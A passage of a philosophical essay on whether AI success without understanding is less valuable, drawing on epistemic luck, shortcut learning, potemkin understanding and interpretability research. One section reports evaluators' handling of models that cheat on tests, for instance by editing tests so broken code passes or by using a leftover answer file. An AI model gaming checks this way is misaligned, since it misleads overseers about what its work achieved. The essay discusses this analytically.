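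People also object that a machine can't answer for its output. If this means that it can't give reasons, the Chinese Room is again a poor example, because the man can hand out excellent replies when someone asks why. If it means that the machine can't take responsibility, the point is stronger. A doctor who gives bad advice can apologise, lose her licence or pay compensation, and that prospect gives her a reason to be careful. But understanding isn't what makes her answerable, since a brilliant twelve-year-old might understand the disease as well as she does and still wouldn't be allowed to prescribe. Other people can also answer for a machine, as the manufacturer and the nurse do for a thermometer's readings. The objection therefore shows that a machine is worth less only where nobody else is willing or able to answer for it, and giving the machine understanding wouldn't by itself solve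 that problem.

The conclusion that a machine without understanding is worth less follows most easily when people want the understanding itself. Chen and colleagues mention the "artificial empathy paradox", in which comforting words lose their perceived value once people realise they came from an AI. A widow who receives a kind letter may want to know that somebody understands her grief, and if nobody does, the letter gives her less than she thought. Few people want this kind of understanding when they ask for a diagnosis or a calculation of how far an object falls.

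This sort of understanding may also require consciousness. Searle links the two, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who rejects the link could think that a program creates understanding without consciousness. Millière and Buckner's survey finds an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Some researchers think only living things can be conscious. Others think the models lack features that future systems might have, such as feedback loops that maintain internal states. However, in a survey of American adults published in 2024, 67% attributed at least some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT.

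If a machine did have conscious understanding, and could enjoy things or suffer, it might matter for its own sake, as a person or a dog does. That is different from being a better source of answers. A conscious machine might be no more accurate than an unconscious one, and less convenient to own, since its owner might have to consider whether it was wrong to run it all night or delete it.

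## Lucky success, reliable success and understanding

Being right by luck is a different fault from being right without understanding. A process can be very reliable with no understanding behind it, and someone who understands a subject thoroughly can still get an answer right by luck. People who think a machine without understanding is worth less sometimes say that it is right only by luck. A buyer would then have little reason to expect more right answers from it, but a lack of understanding doesn't show that the machine's success is luck.

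### Gusts of wind and force fields

You are right by luck, in the sense used here, if you could easily have been wrong by the same method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses two archers to show that this can happen in different ways. One archer shoots well, but a freak gust blows her arrow off course, then a second gust blows it back and it hits the target. Philosophers call this intervening luck because the luck comes between her shot and its success, so her good aim doesn't explain why the arrow hit.

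In Pritchard's example, nothing disturbs the other archer's arrow. But every target on the range except the one she happens to choose has a force field that would have repelled her arrow. This is environmental luck. Her skill explains the hit as well as it ordinarily would, although it would have failed at any other target there. Pritchard thinks her hit is still an achievement, unlike that of the archer who needed the second gust.

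Beliefs can be lucky in the same two ways. A walker sees a rock that looks exactly like a sheep and concludes there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is hidden behind the rock and has nothing to do with her belief. A driver sees a barn and believes it is a barn. He is right, but the fields around him are full of façades that look just like barns from the road, and he has stopped at the only real one.

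For a long time, many philosophers assumed that the driver doesn't know he is looking at a barn. But in one study, over 80% of participants said that someone in a similar position does know, and in another, most professional philosophers said the same.

The driver's case also shows why we need to say where a method is reliable. He can identify barns by sight very well in the country as a whole, but very badly in this valley. If the valley has 99 façades for every real barn, he will be right about one time in a hundred there. This kind of luck rarely lasts, because anyone who keeps using a method in surroundings where it is unreliable soon starts to fail.

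### A thermometer in the head

The American philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a man who is reliably right about the temperature and has no idea why. Filosofie Magazine's *Een goed gevoel voor temperatuur* (2026), a Dutch introduction to the case, calls him Mr Truetemp and says he has not noticed that he has a device called a tempucomp. In Lehrer's story, a surgeon has put the device in his head, where it measures the temperature and makes him think of the right figure. For example, he correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees without ever checking a thermometer.

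Lehrer used the case against reliabilism. He thought that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, however reliable the device is, because he has no reason to trust the thoughts that come into his head. Even if Lehrer was right, Truetemp isn't lucky in the way the driver is. The device would have given him the right figure on a colder day or in another town. Perhaps he was lucky to get a competent surgeon, but luck in acquiring an ability is different from luck in using it.

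Truetemp lacks two things that are easy to confuse. He doesn't know where his thoughts about the temperature come from, and they don't help him understand why the day is so hot. A meteorologist with the same implant might understand the heatwave and still not know why figures kept coming into her head. If the surgeon told Truetemp about the device, he would have an excellent reason to trust it but would learn nothing about the weather. Sosa would say that he had moved from animal knowledge towards reflective knowledge. Animal knowledge is roughly true belief through ability, and reflective knowledge also requires a second ability that accounts for the success of the first. Neither kind of knowledge would help him understand why one day is hotter than another.

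LOOK-UP is rather like Truetemp. If its entries come from careful measurements, its answer for a two-second fall is no accident, even though nothing in the program represents why objects fall that far.

EQUATION can be right by luck. Suppose air resistance shortens a two-second fall from 19.6 metres to 19.0, and the user's stopwatch runs slow and shows 1.97 seconds. The formula leaves out air resistance and the time she enters is too short, but the two errors cancel out, like the two gusts of wind, and the program returns 19.0 metres. A user with an accurate stopwatch who looked up two seconds in the table would also get 19.0, but her answer would be right because somebody had measured such a fall.

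### Can understanding itself be lucky?

Kvanvig thinks a person can understand something even when luck keeps her from knowing it. He imagines someone who reads a book about how the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America. Everything in the book is true, and afterwards she can answer any question about the subject. But most other books on the subject are full of errors, and she had no reason to prefer this one. Kvanvig says that she may not know any of what she read, because she could easily have ended up with false beliefs. He thinks she still understands it, because once her beliefs are true, understanding depends only on how well she sees the connections between them.

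Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, replies with an example about a blacksmith. Becky sees his hammer come down on a chestnut, which shatters, and she concludes that the blow shattered it. Usually she would be wrong, because the blacksmith normally heats his anvil until the chestnuts burst by themselves and, for fun, times his swing so that the hammer just grazes each one as it bursts. This time he forgot to heat the anvil, so the hammer did shatter the chestnut. Grimm thinks that if Becky would have been wrong about 99 chestnuts out of 100, she doesn't understand why this one shattered.

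Grimm also asks how the author of the accurate Comanche book came to be right. If the author made everything up and happened to be right, it is hard to believe that he or his reader understands the history. If the author is an expert and only the reader's choice of book was lucky, Grimm allows that she may understand the history, but thinks she may well know it too. He borrows an example from John Hawthorne, in which six children pick books at random and only one book gives the right capital of Austria. When Hawthorne asks people which child knows the capital, they name the one whose book said Vienna.

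Whether we would say this depends on the details. If the Comanche reader had already believed everything in twenty books of nonsense about dinosaurs and space travel, we would hesitate to say she knew anything from the twenty-first. Grimm thinks we would hesitate just as much to say she understood it. The two judgements change together, as you would expect if understanding is a kind of knowledge.

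Pritchard takes a middle position. Suppose you ask a fire officer why your house burned down, and he correctly blames the wiring. Everyone else in the street is only dressed as a fire officer and would have told you something false. Pritchard thinks that you don't know why the house burned down, but that you do understand why, because your only luck was in asking the real officer. If you had asked someone in costume who happened to guess right, you would have neither knowledge nor understanding.

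The Stanford Encyclopedia classifies Kvanvig as a strong compatibilist, Pritchard as a moderate compatibilist and Grimm as an incompatibilist. In one sentence it says that "incompatibilists" think neither kind of luck undermines understanding, but the context makes clear that this should read "strong compatibilists".

Rohwer defends Kvanvig's side. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she points out that everything the listener learns from the man in costume comes from one bad source. People often piece an explanation together from several sources, some good and some bad, and Rohwer thinks they can understand the result even if intervening luck was involved. In *Understanding, Grasping and Luck* (2013), Khalifa argues that existing arguments don't show that understanding can be lucky, because understanding requires a reliable way of evaluating explanations. This seems an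 inadequate reply to Pritchard, since you could be good at evaluating explanations and still live on a street full of convincing impostors.

For machines, this is partly a dispute about how much the history of their training matters. Suppose a firm trains a model on a few history books picked at random, and the one about the Comanche turns out to be accurate. On Kvanvig's view, the model could understand the subject as well as if the firm had chosen the book carefully. On Grimm's view, we would first have to ask whether the book's author knew what he was talking about. A user who asks about the Comanche doesn't need to care who is right, because her answers will be correct either way. She should be more careful if she asks about the Apache, because the firm picked that book at random too and it may be inaccurate.

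### What people say about lucky understanding

Kvanvig and Grimm rely on what it seems natural to say about their examples. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, in *Folk Attributions of Understanding*, tested whether other people would say the same things. In five online experiments, adults in the United States read a short story and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the main character knew or understood something. The researchers kept the answers of 460 people and left out 245 others who got a comprehension question wrong. They say including them wouldn't have changed the general pattern.

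| People | The lucky case | Effect of luck on the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 154 | Becky at the blacksmith's, or Becky hallucinating exactly what is in front of her | None significant at the blacksmith's; ratings near the midpoint for the hallucination |
| 46 | The same two stories, with each person rating both knowledge and understanding | Ratings again high at the blacksmith's and near the midpoint for the hallucination |
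| 80 | Lightning strikes a swamp and forms a man who happens to believe the truth about Mercury's orbit | A small drop |
| 82 | A reader picks the only accurate book about the Comanche | None significant |
| 98 | A reader's book about the Comanche is accurate, but its author hallucinated all of it | A drop in three ratings out of four |

The manuscript gives exact averages for a variant of the second experiment, in which people rated whether Becky knew or understood *that* the chestnut exploded. When the luck lay only in her surroundings, the average rating was 6.62 for knowing and 6.50 for understanding. When she was hallucinating, the averages were 4.22 and 4.33. So people readily credited Becky with knowledge and understanding even when she could easily have been wrong, but much less so when the exploding chestnut had played no part in causing her belief.

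Richard Foley invented the man from the swamp and thought he would have a great deal of knowledge, while Kvanvig credits him with understanding but no knowledge. Participants granted him both, only a little less readily than they granted them to someone who had studied physics in the usual way. That seems reasonable, because he was lucky only at the beginning and will keep being right about Mercury for as long as he remembers what he believes.

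Kvanvig predicted that people would be more willing to grant lucky understanding than lucky knowledge, but this prediction failed in every experiment. (The manuscript's table of possible results swaps two rows and so shows him predicting the opposite, but the text below it states his view correctly.) Luck made only one difference, and it went the other way. When the book's author had been hallucinating, people were less willing to say that the reader understood the history, but not significantly less willing to say that she knew it.

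These results are weaker evidence for Grimm than against Kvanvig. People's judgements about knowledge and understanding did change together, as Grimm said they would, but most people thought that Becky understood the chestnut, and he thinks she didn't. The samples were also small, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest difference. Only about 20 people answered the same question about the same version of a story in the first three experiments, and about 40 did in the last two. *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action* (Pavese, Henne and Beddor, 2023), by contrast, reports experiments in which luck seemed to count against saying that someone knew how to do something or did it intentionally.

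In a separate paper, Wilkenfeld and the same co-authors found that when a character had very little explanatory information, people were more reluctant to say that she understood than that she knew. The more reluctant they were, the less willing they were to defer to her as an expert. In ordinary speech, then, the complaint that someone doesn't understand seems to have more to do with how little she can explain than with luck.

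### Good actions and wrong explanations

A machine that does the right thing and then explains it wrongly may seem to have been lucky. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) gave language models two kinds of technical work and compared how often their actions succeeded with how often their explanations did. He mainly used Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.2 as a check, and ran the experiments in December 2025 and January 2026.

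In the first task, the model tried to speed up ten standard test programs by giving hints to the compiler, the software that turns a programmer's code into instructions for a processor. It could choose from twelve hints, such as to write out several passes of a loop in a row. In each of ten rounds per program, the model received a few measurements from the processor, proposed a cause of the slowness, chose a hint and received the result. An action succeeded if it improved the outcome, and an explanation succeeded if the measurements changed as the model had predicted.

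The actions succeeded 72% of the time and the explanations only 41%. The model's explanation for one program was that its hints would reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor doesn't find the data it needs in its fastest memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed from 22.2%.

In the second task, the model adjusted the settings of a small neural network that was learning to classify pictures. It could choose from 24 changes and see fairly directly how the learning was going. This time its explanations succeeded more often than its actions, 90% versus 60%. In one round, it correctly said that a change of training method had made the learning unstable. It then chose a common remedy, capping the size of each adjustment, but the network's error score on pictures held back from training rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

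The two gaps differ by 61 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 33.1 to 91.3, so the real difference could be anywhere from about half to one and a half times the observed one. Chacón Sartori claims only that good action can occur without good explanation and vice versa, not that this usually happens. Two tasks are enough to support that claim if the measurements are sound.

It isn't clear that they are. The first task recorded only three measurements from the processor, so a correct explanation of a faster program was likely to fail if it relied on anything else. The second task offered twice as many actions, and the advice that models could have read about it is less settled. Its figures also appear to come from a single run of ten rounds, with nine good explanations and six good actions. An appendix reports far lower rates of successful action, 33% and 20%, from a test of how many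 earlier rounds the model should see, with no explanation of how they fit with the 72%. This is one author's work, and somebody else should repeat it before anyone relies on the numbers. His public data and code should help.

If the results hold up, the second task casts doubt on the assumption that a machine with good explanations is the better one to have. An engineer gets little from a correct diagnosis and a bad remedy, unless she can think of a better remedy herself. Doctors also identify diseases they can't treat, but as Chacón Sartori points out, a good doctor recognizes when this happens and refers the patient to someone else. The model prescribed its remedies with the same confidence whether or not they were likely to work.

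### Was the model lucky?

Chacón Sartori describes the model's success with the compiler as luck, because the action "happened to be correct despite the faulty explanation". The model succeeded in 72 of 100 attempts (ten rounds on ten programs), and whether chance could explain this depends on how many of the hints would have helped. If half would have helped, a model that chose blindly would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing this well, assuming that the attempts were independent. If seven in ten would have helped, blind choice would do about as well as the model did. He doesn't report how often a blind choice succeeds, so we can't tell whether the model was good at the task or the task was easy.

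Any one success still involves some luck, since a method that works 72% of the time could easily have failed. But that luck can't come from the wrong explanations. In the second task, the explanations were mostly right but the actions succeeded only 60% of the time, so each success there involved more luck.

His own theory also counts against calling the model lucky. He suggests that its actions succeeded because training had given it genuine rules of thumb, such as that nested loops with short bodies run faster if you write out several passes. If so, the success came from a kind of ability. He also argues that the model's actions aren't based on its explanations, in which case a bad explanation doesn't discredit the action. A chess grandmaster may see the right move at once and give a journalist a poor account of why it works, but nobody would say that she won by luck. Richard Nisbett and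 Timothy Wilson showed in 1977 that people, too, often explain their choices with reasons that didn't influence those choices.

The explanation would matter if the model had acted on it. Suppose it chose a hint because it predicted fewer cache misses, and the program ran faster for some unrelated reason. Its success would then be a case of intervening luck, like that of the walker who is right about the sheep because of a rock. That may have happened in some rounds, but it is unlikely to have happened in most of them, because false theories don't usually lead to the right action repeatedly.

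Environmental luck is a more plausible diagnosis. *Environmental Luck and the Structure of Understanding* describes it as a case in which someone forms a belief in a way that typically gives knowledge, but the belief is true this time in significant part because of her surroundings, and she could easily have been wrong. The model's rules of thumb work because today's processors and programs resemble the ones people wrote about in its training text. The same rules might fail on very different hardware.

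But every ability depends on its surroundings. An archer would miss on the Moon if she aimed as she does on Earth, yet we don't call her hits on Earth lucky. The archer among the force fields was lucky because the targets that would have defeated her were right next to the one she chose. So whether the model was lucky depends on how close the bad cases are. They may hardly ever come up at a firm that runs ordinary programs on ordinary processors, but they may come up every day at one that is about to change its processors or whose customers send in peculiar code. The same model could be competent at the first firm and, when it succeeded, lucky at the second.

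Understanding wouldn't necessarily protect a machine against this kind of luck. The driver among the façades may know everything about how farmers build barns, but that won't help him from the road. He would need to be able to tell a façade from a barn, or at least know that there were façades nearby. Similarly, a machine that explained every faster program correctly could do badly on the next batch if it couldn't tell that those programs were of a different kind.

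It is also odd to call a success lucky because of something that may change later. If a new kind of processor makes the model's advice useless next year, this year's advice was still good, and not by accident. The owner does face a risk, but she can reduce it, for example by testing the model again whenever she changes her equipment.

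## Whether success without understanding breaks down on new cases

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to understand arithmetic. His owner, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him for years, and by 1904 Hans was answering sums in front of crowds by tapping a hoof. Von Osten doesn't seem to have been a fraud. He charged no admission, and Hans answered strangers correctly even when von Osten was away. A committee that included a zoo director and a circus manager looked for tricks and found none.

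The psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask the horse Hans questions they couldn't answer, for example by holding up a numbered card without looking at it. Hans was right about nine times in ten when the questioner knew the answer, but less than one time in ten when the questioner didn't. He did just as badly when blinkers hid the questioner. Pfungst noticed that people leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, and lifted their heads slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. Pfungst could make him stop at any number by moving his own head, and later took the horse's role himself, tapping out numbers that other people had in mind.

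Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to small movements by people who knew the answer. Asking him more sums in the usual way would never have revealed this, because his method failed only when nobody he could see knew the answer. Those are the cases where a calculator is useful. Noticing movements that a committee of experts had missed was a real skill, but it didn't involve understanding numbers.

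Machines can succeed in a similar way by relying on a shortcut, a cue that correlates with the right answer in the data at hand but doesn't make it right. The view that understanding is valuable because it makes later answers correct depends on such machines failing when the cases change. LOOK-UP's failure on new questions was only an assumption in the earlier calculation, where it lost its lead once about one question in twelve was new.

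### Hospital marks and swapped words

In 2018, John Zech and colleagues published a study of neural networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. They trained one network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health in Maryland, then tested it on new patients from both sites and on patients from Indiana University. They scored it by the chance that it would rate a random patient with pneumonia as more likely to have the disease than a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new patients from the training sites and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

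About a third of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with roughly 1% of the Maryland ones. A network could tell almost perfectly which of the two hospitals an image came from, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the corner to show left and right. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have scored 0.861. When the researchers made pneumonia ten times more common in one hospital's training images than in the other's, scores rose for new patients from those hospitals but not for patients from Indiana.

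This is good evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut. It did worse in Indiana, but 0.815 is still far better than guessing, so it must also have learned something about pneumonia. Hans's answers, by contrast, became useless when he wore blinkers.

The drop is larger in the language case. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), studied models that classify whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that the models mostly checked whether every word of the second sentence appeared in the first, a shortcut that usually gave the right answer in the training data. They generated 30,000 new pairs, and the shortcut gave the wrong answer on half of them. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT, a language model from Google, scored 84% on the ordinary test. It was nearly always right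 on the new pairs where the shortcut worked, but where the shortcut failed it scored below 20% on each of the three kinds of pair they tried, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

McCoy and two colleagues followed this up in 2020 by training 100 copies of BERT on the same data, with only random differences in training. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. But when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", some copies were never right and the best was right 66% of the time, a difference the ordinary test didn't reveal.

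Carlini's remedy worked here, since BERT did very well after the researchers added similar pairs to its training data. Today's chatbots can also handle sentences like these easily. The experiments show that a model that succeeds by shortcut can fail badly on new cases, but they don't measure how often this happens in current models.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

More recently, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues tested whether models can use the concepts they define (*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a line of a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme. The researchers think no human would combine these answers. They call such failures potemkins, after the fake villages that Prince Potemkin is supposed to have built.

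Their argument starts with why exams work for people. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to catch her. An interpretation of a concept sorts every possible definition or example into valid and invalid. A set of questions is a keystone if any human interpretation that is correct on those questions is correct on everything. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation is correct on a keystone but not on everything. An exam designed for people can therefore mislead when a model takes it, because models may misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't.

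The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the sunk cost fallacy, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | Wrong answers overall | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 28% | 24% (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
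| Write an example that meets set conditions | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit an example so that it fits or doesn't fit | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 52% (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

The paper gives 0.55 for the first task because it doubles the error rate, so that 1 means no better than guessing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reasonably criticizes this for making the results harder to read. But the post also halves the rates for writing and editing, which the paper doesn't appear to have doubled, and so makes the models look better than they were.

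The post's more serious objection is that nobody gave people the same tasks. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for humans. The researchers reply that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes, but they support this with selected examples. Without human error rates, we can't tell how much of the 28% or 40% is specific to machines.

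They also tried requiring a model to classify several examples correctly, in addition to giving a definition, before they checked whether it could handle ten more. This improved the results only modestly. But if a model had to get all ten right, the standard was strict, since a model that was right 90% of the time would fail about two times in three.

In a second procedure, each model answered a question from a standard benchmark, wrote and answered related questions, and then graded its answers in a separate conversation. The models disagreed with themselves about 31% of the time (0.62 after doubling). In one example, a Claude model correctly said that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected its own answer. This was a mistake about cousins, but the model made it while grading, so a user would still have received the right answer.

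Queloz and Beckmann suggest that the results are surprising because people who can explain an idea well can usually apply it too, so we infer one ability from the other. A language model may explain and apply an idea through separate mechanisms of uneven quality, so a good explanation from a model is weaker evidence about its other answers than one from a person would be.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment on the models of 2026, but several related studies have looked for similar gaps. *CORE* (2025) examined mathematics exercises that GPT-4o had failed because of conceptual errors, and found that in most cases the model could state the relevant definition correctly. For example, it could recite the rational root theorem, which says which fractions can be solutions of certain equations. Because the study started from failures, it doesn't show how often GPT-4o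 applied such theorems correctly.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list the acceptable answers. On one set of problems, GPT-5.1 scored 0.93 for judging but only 0.67 for listing when it had to answer at once. In a further test, apparently with a chance to reason first, it scored 0.98 for listing and the gap almost vanished. Claude Opus 4.8's gap on the same problems was only 0.08 without reasoning and fell to about 0.04 in the further test. Both models still had a large gap on computer code when they had to answer at once.

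The results in *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) are less encouraging, but they come from smaller models. The models played sellers who compete by choosing where to set up. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy about 30% of the time but carried one out only once in 135 attempts. GPT-5-mini carried one out between 7% and 26% of the time, depending on the instructions. With the most helpful instructions, it acted correctly as often as it described a correct strategy, though not always in the same cases.

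These gaps seem to shrink in stronger models and when a model has time to reason, as you would expect if some of the 2025 results came from models answering too quickly. But the gaps haven't disappeared, so users still have reason to test a model on the job they want done instead of asking it to explain the job.

### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones, recorded at regular intervals. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming each planet stays where it is.

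The researchers then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, which says that the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub> / r²

They trained the network further on a small share of the true forces and had it predict the rest, which it did badly. They also used software to search for the formula that best described its predictions, and got a different one for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m<sub>1</sub>)), under which gravity wouldn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and speeds recovered Newton's law every time.

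That comparison favours the simple method. A planet's path reveals almost nothing about its mass, because a heavy planet and a light one follow nearly the same orbit around a star, so the network couldn't calculate the force from the path alone. The researchers reduced this problem by giving the network two true forces from each test orbit, enough for someone who knew the law to calculate the others. But the network still had to infer the masses, which the simple method was given.

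They also tested three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, ten of them labeled with a number, and had to predict the numbers for the rest. The researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces. Anyone who guessed this could have calculated all the others from one of the ten, but most of the predictions were poor. These models can state Newton's law, so they apparently didn't recognize that it applied. The test was small, with five solar systems for each model, and all three models date from 2025.

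The network did extremely well on new cases of the kind it was trained on, but failed when it had to predict how strongly the star pulls a planet rather than where the planet will be. That failure doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know where to point a telescope, but it makes the network useless for planning a spacecraft's route unless someone trains it on spacecraft.

### When the missing law doesn't matter

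The same researchers trained five kinds of network on records of games of Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on a board. Each network's top predicted move was legal more than 99% of the time. But a network can identify legal moves without tracking the whole board, and when the researchers adapted the networks to new tasks, the networks often confused different boards that allowed the same next moves.

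Vafa and colleagues' published figures don't support their claim that networks that kept the boards apart better also did better on new questions, such as which colour has more discs. If true, the claim would directly support the instrumental view. The paper gives the correlations without plus or minus signs. For a question about the discs on the edge of the board, the correlation recalculated from the paper's tables is −0.96, so the networks that scored better at separating boards did worse on the question. One untrained network accounts for much of this correlation, which is weaker but still negative when that network is left out.

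The tables show more clearly that training on game records helped every kind of network with every new question. The type of network used in language models improved from 75% to 96% accuracy at judging which colour had more discs. The networks' grasp of the board was incomplete, but what they had learned still helped with questions they hadn't trained on.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure with gravity partly to how the first network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 steps and treated every step as a separate word, so the network had to learn that step 3,000 is next to step 3,001, and it did so poorly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added small errors to the training data so that the network learned to recover from its own mistakes.

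They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, it represented the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly and the force less precisely. With only two, the reverse was true. So the first network was rather like Kepler's account, which described the shapes of orbits, and the second was more like Newton's, which explained them.

On the cases Liu and colleagues tested, the Kepler-like network made better predictions than the Newton-like one, even though the Newton-like one had learned the deeper law. The Kepler-like network fits a curve through many points, which makes it less sensitive to small errors. The researchers suspect that the Newton-like network would do better on cases completely unlike its training, but they call this speculation and didn't test it.

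### Games without instructions

The opposite sort of evidence comes from tests that a system can't pass by remembering answers. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small computer games without instructions, so a player has to experiment to find out what each move does and how to win. The foundation keeps the games used for scoring private. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model scored about 0.5% when the test came out. In September 2026, the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on its standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves.

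A program like LOOK-UP would score close to zero, because nobody could have put the right moves in its table. Whatever Astra does, it works in games whose rules the model had to discover for itself, which is much of what people hoped to get from understanding. An ability theorist could count the score as part of what it is to understand the games. Dr Decode would count it only as evidence, though fairly strong, that the model builds some account of how each game works.

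The score doesn't show how new the games were to Astra. Developers can train a model on the published examples and on thousands of imitations, and games by the same designers may share patterns that a model can use as a shortcut. The score also doesn't show what the model would do with a patient, because a person or a model can learn new games quickly without understanding medicine.

Astra's missing 37 points must have had a lot to do with difficulty keeping track of a long game, because the model scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which used features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in view. The missing points therefore don't measure how much of the test Astra didn't understand. Someone could reply that the extra software supplied some of the understanding, but a notepad also helps people play better without understanding the game itself.

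### How evaluators count cheating

People who measure AI models already care how a model gets its results. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and over 270 hours. The estimate depends on how you score the tasks on which the model cheated, and METR called none of the three values robust. The lowest must come from counting those tasks as failures and the highest from counting them as successes, while the middle one presumably leaves them out.

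Some cheating earns a good mark for a bad result. If a model is asked to repair a program and instead changes the tests so that the broken program passes, even someone who cares only about correct results will say its output is wrong. But a model might also find the correct answer in a file that the testers forgot to remove. That answer is as good as anyone else's, so a tester who refuses to count it is objecting to how the model got it.

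She has a practical reason to object, since the customer's problems won't come with an answer file. This gives the instrumental view some support, but an indifferentist who cares about reliability can accept it too. It also doesn't show that the model lacked understanding. A model may need to understand the testing software very well to find its weakness, and it might have been able to do the task honestly.

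### What a failure proves

Queloz and Beckmann think people developed the concept of understanding to pick out those whose competence is robust, so it is natural to conclude from a failure on a new case that understanding was missing. This works quite well as a rule of thumb about people, but those who understand a subject also fail on new cases. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier understood Newton's theory as well as anybody. In 1846, he used Newton's laws to work out where an unknown planet must be, and observers found Neptune close to that spot. He later applied the same laws to an oddity in Mercury's orbit and wrongly predicted another planet, because Mercury's orbit depends on something that Newton's theory leaves out.

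New cases are also often harder. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) had AI models manage a warehouse's orders through a series of disruptions and recorded whether they identified the problem each week. Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of stock in 34% of the weeks when it diagnosed the problem correctly and 19% of the weeks when it didn't. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 26% and 14%. Severe problems are easier to notice and harder to fix, so these figures don't show that correct diagnosis causes shortages, and *STOCKTAKE* rightly warns against using them to rank models.

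How much a failure proves therefore depends on how often a system that did understand would also fail. Suppose you think a machine is as likely to understand its subject as not, and that without understanding it would fail a certain question 90% of the time. If it would fail 60% of the time even with understanding, a failure raises the probability that it lacks understanding only from 50% to 60%. If it would fail just 10% of the time with understanding, the probability rises to 90%. The sentence about the doctor and the actor is a good test because hardly anyone who understands English would get it wrong.

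To find out whether a lack of understanding causes failures, researchers would need to compare systems that did equally well on the old cases and differ in whether they understand. They couldn't use success on new cases to decide which ones understand, because then the answer would be true by definition. They would have to go by something else, such as what the systems represent internally. Both kinds would then face the same new cases, and the researchers would compare how far each kind fell:

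(old score − new score, without understanding) − (old score − new score, with understanding)

If systems with and without understanding both fell from 95% to 70%, the new cases were harder. If the systems with understanding fell only to 90%, the 20-point difference would be evidence for the instrumental view, provided the systems were otherwise alike in size and training. There would also have to be enough systems to rule out chance, which can have a large effect, as the 100 copies of BERT show.

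The two planet networks come close to what this requires. They were trained only on elliptical orbits, but a comet that passes the sun once and never returns follows a different curve under the same law of gravity. If the Newton-like network lost much less accuracy on such comets than the Kepler-like one, encoding that law would have helped it with a new case. If both failed equally badly, perhaps because the comets moved faster than anything in their training, the law would not have helped, even though it still applied.

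## What the inside of a model shows about how it gets its answers

Researchers can investigate how a language model produces an answer by recording what it computes, changing part of the computation, and checking whether the answer changes. They need such experiments because opening the model's file doesn't reveal its method. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out a network's procedures in this way. In principle, it could show that one of two equally accurate models works like LOOK-UP and the other like EQUATION.

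### Features and how to test them

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer reads from a shared list of numbers and adds its results for later layers to use. The list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Models seem to represent a concept as a direction in this space, and the further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Researchers call such a direction a feature.

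*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature became active when a text mentioned the bridge, whatever the language or wording, and when the model received a picture of it. Other bridges and other sights in San Francisco activated it only weakly. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

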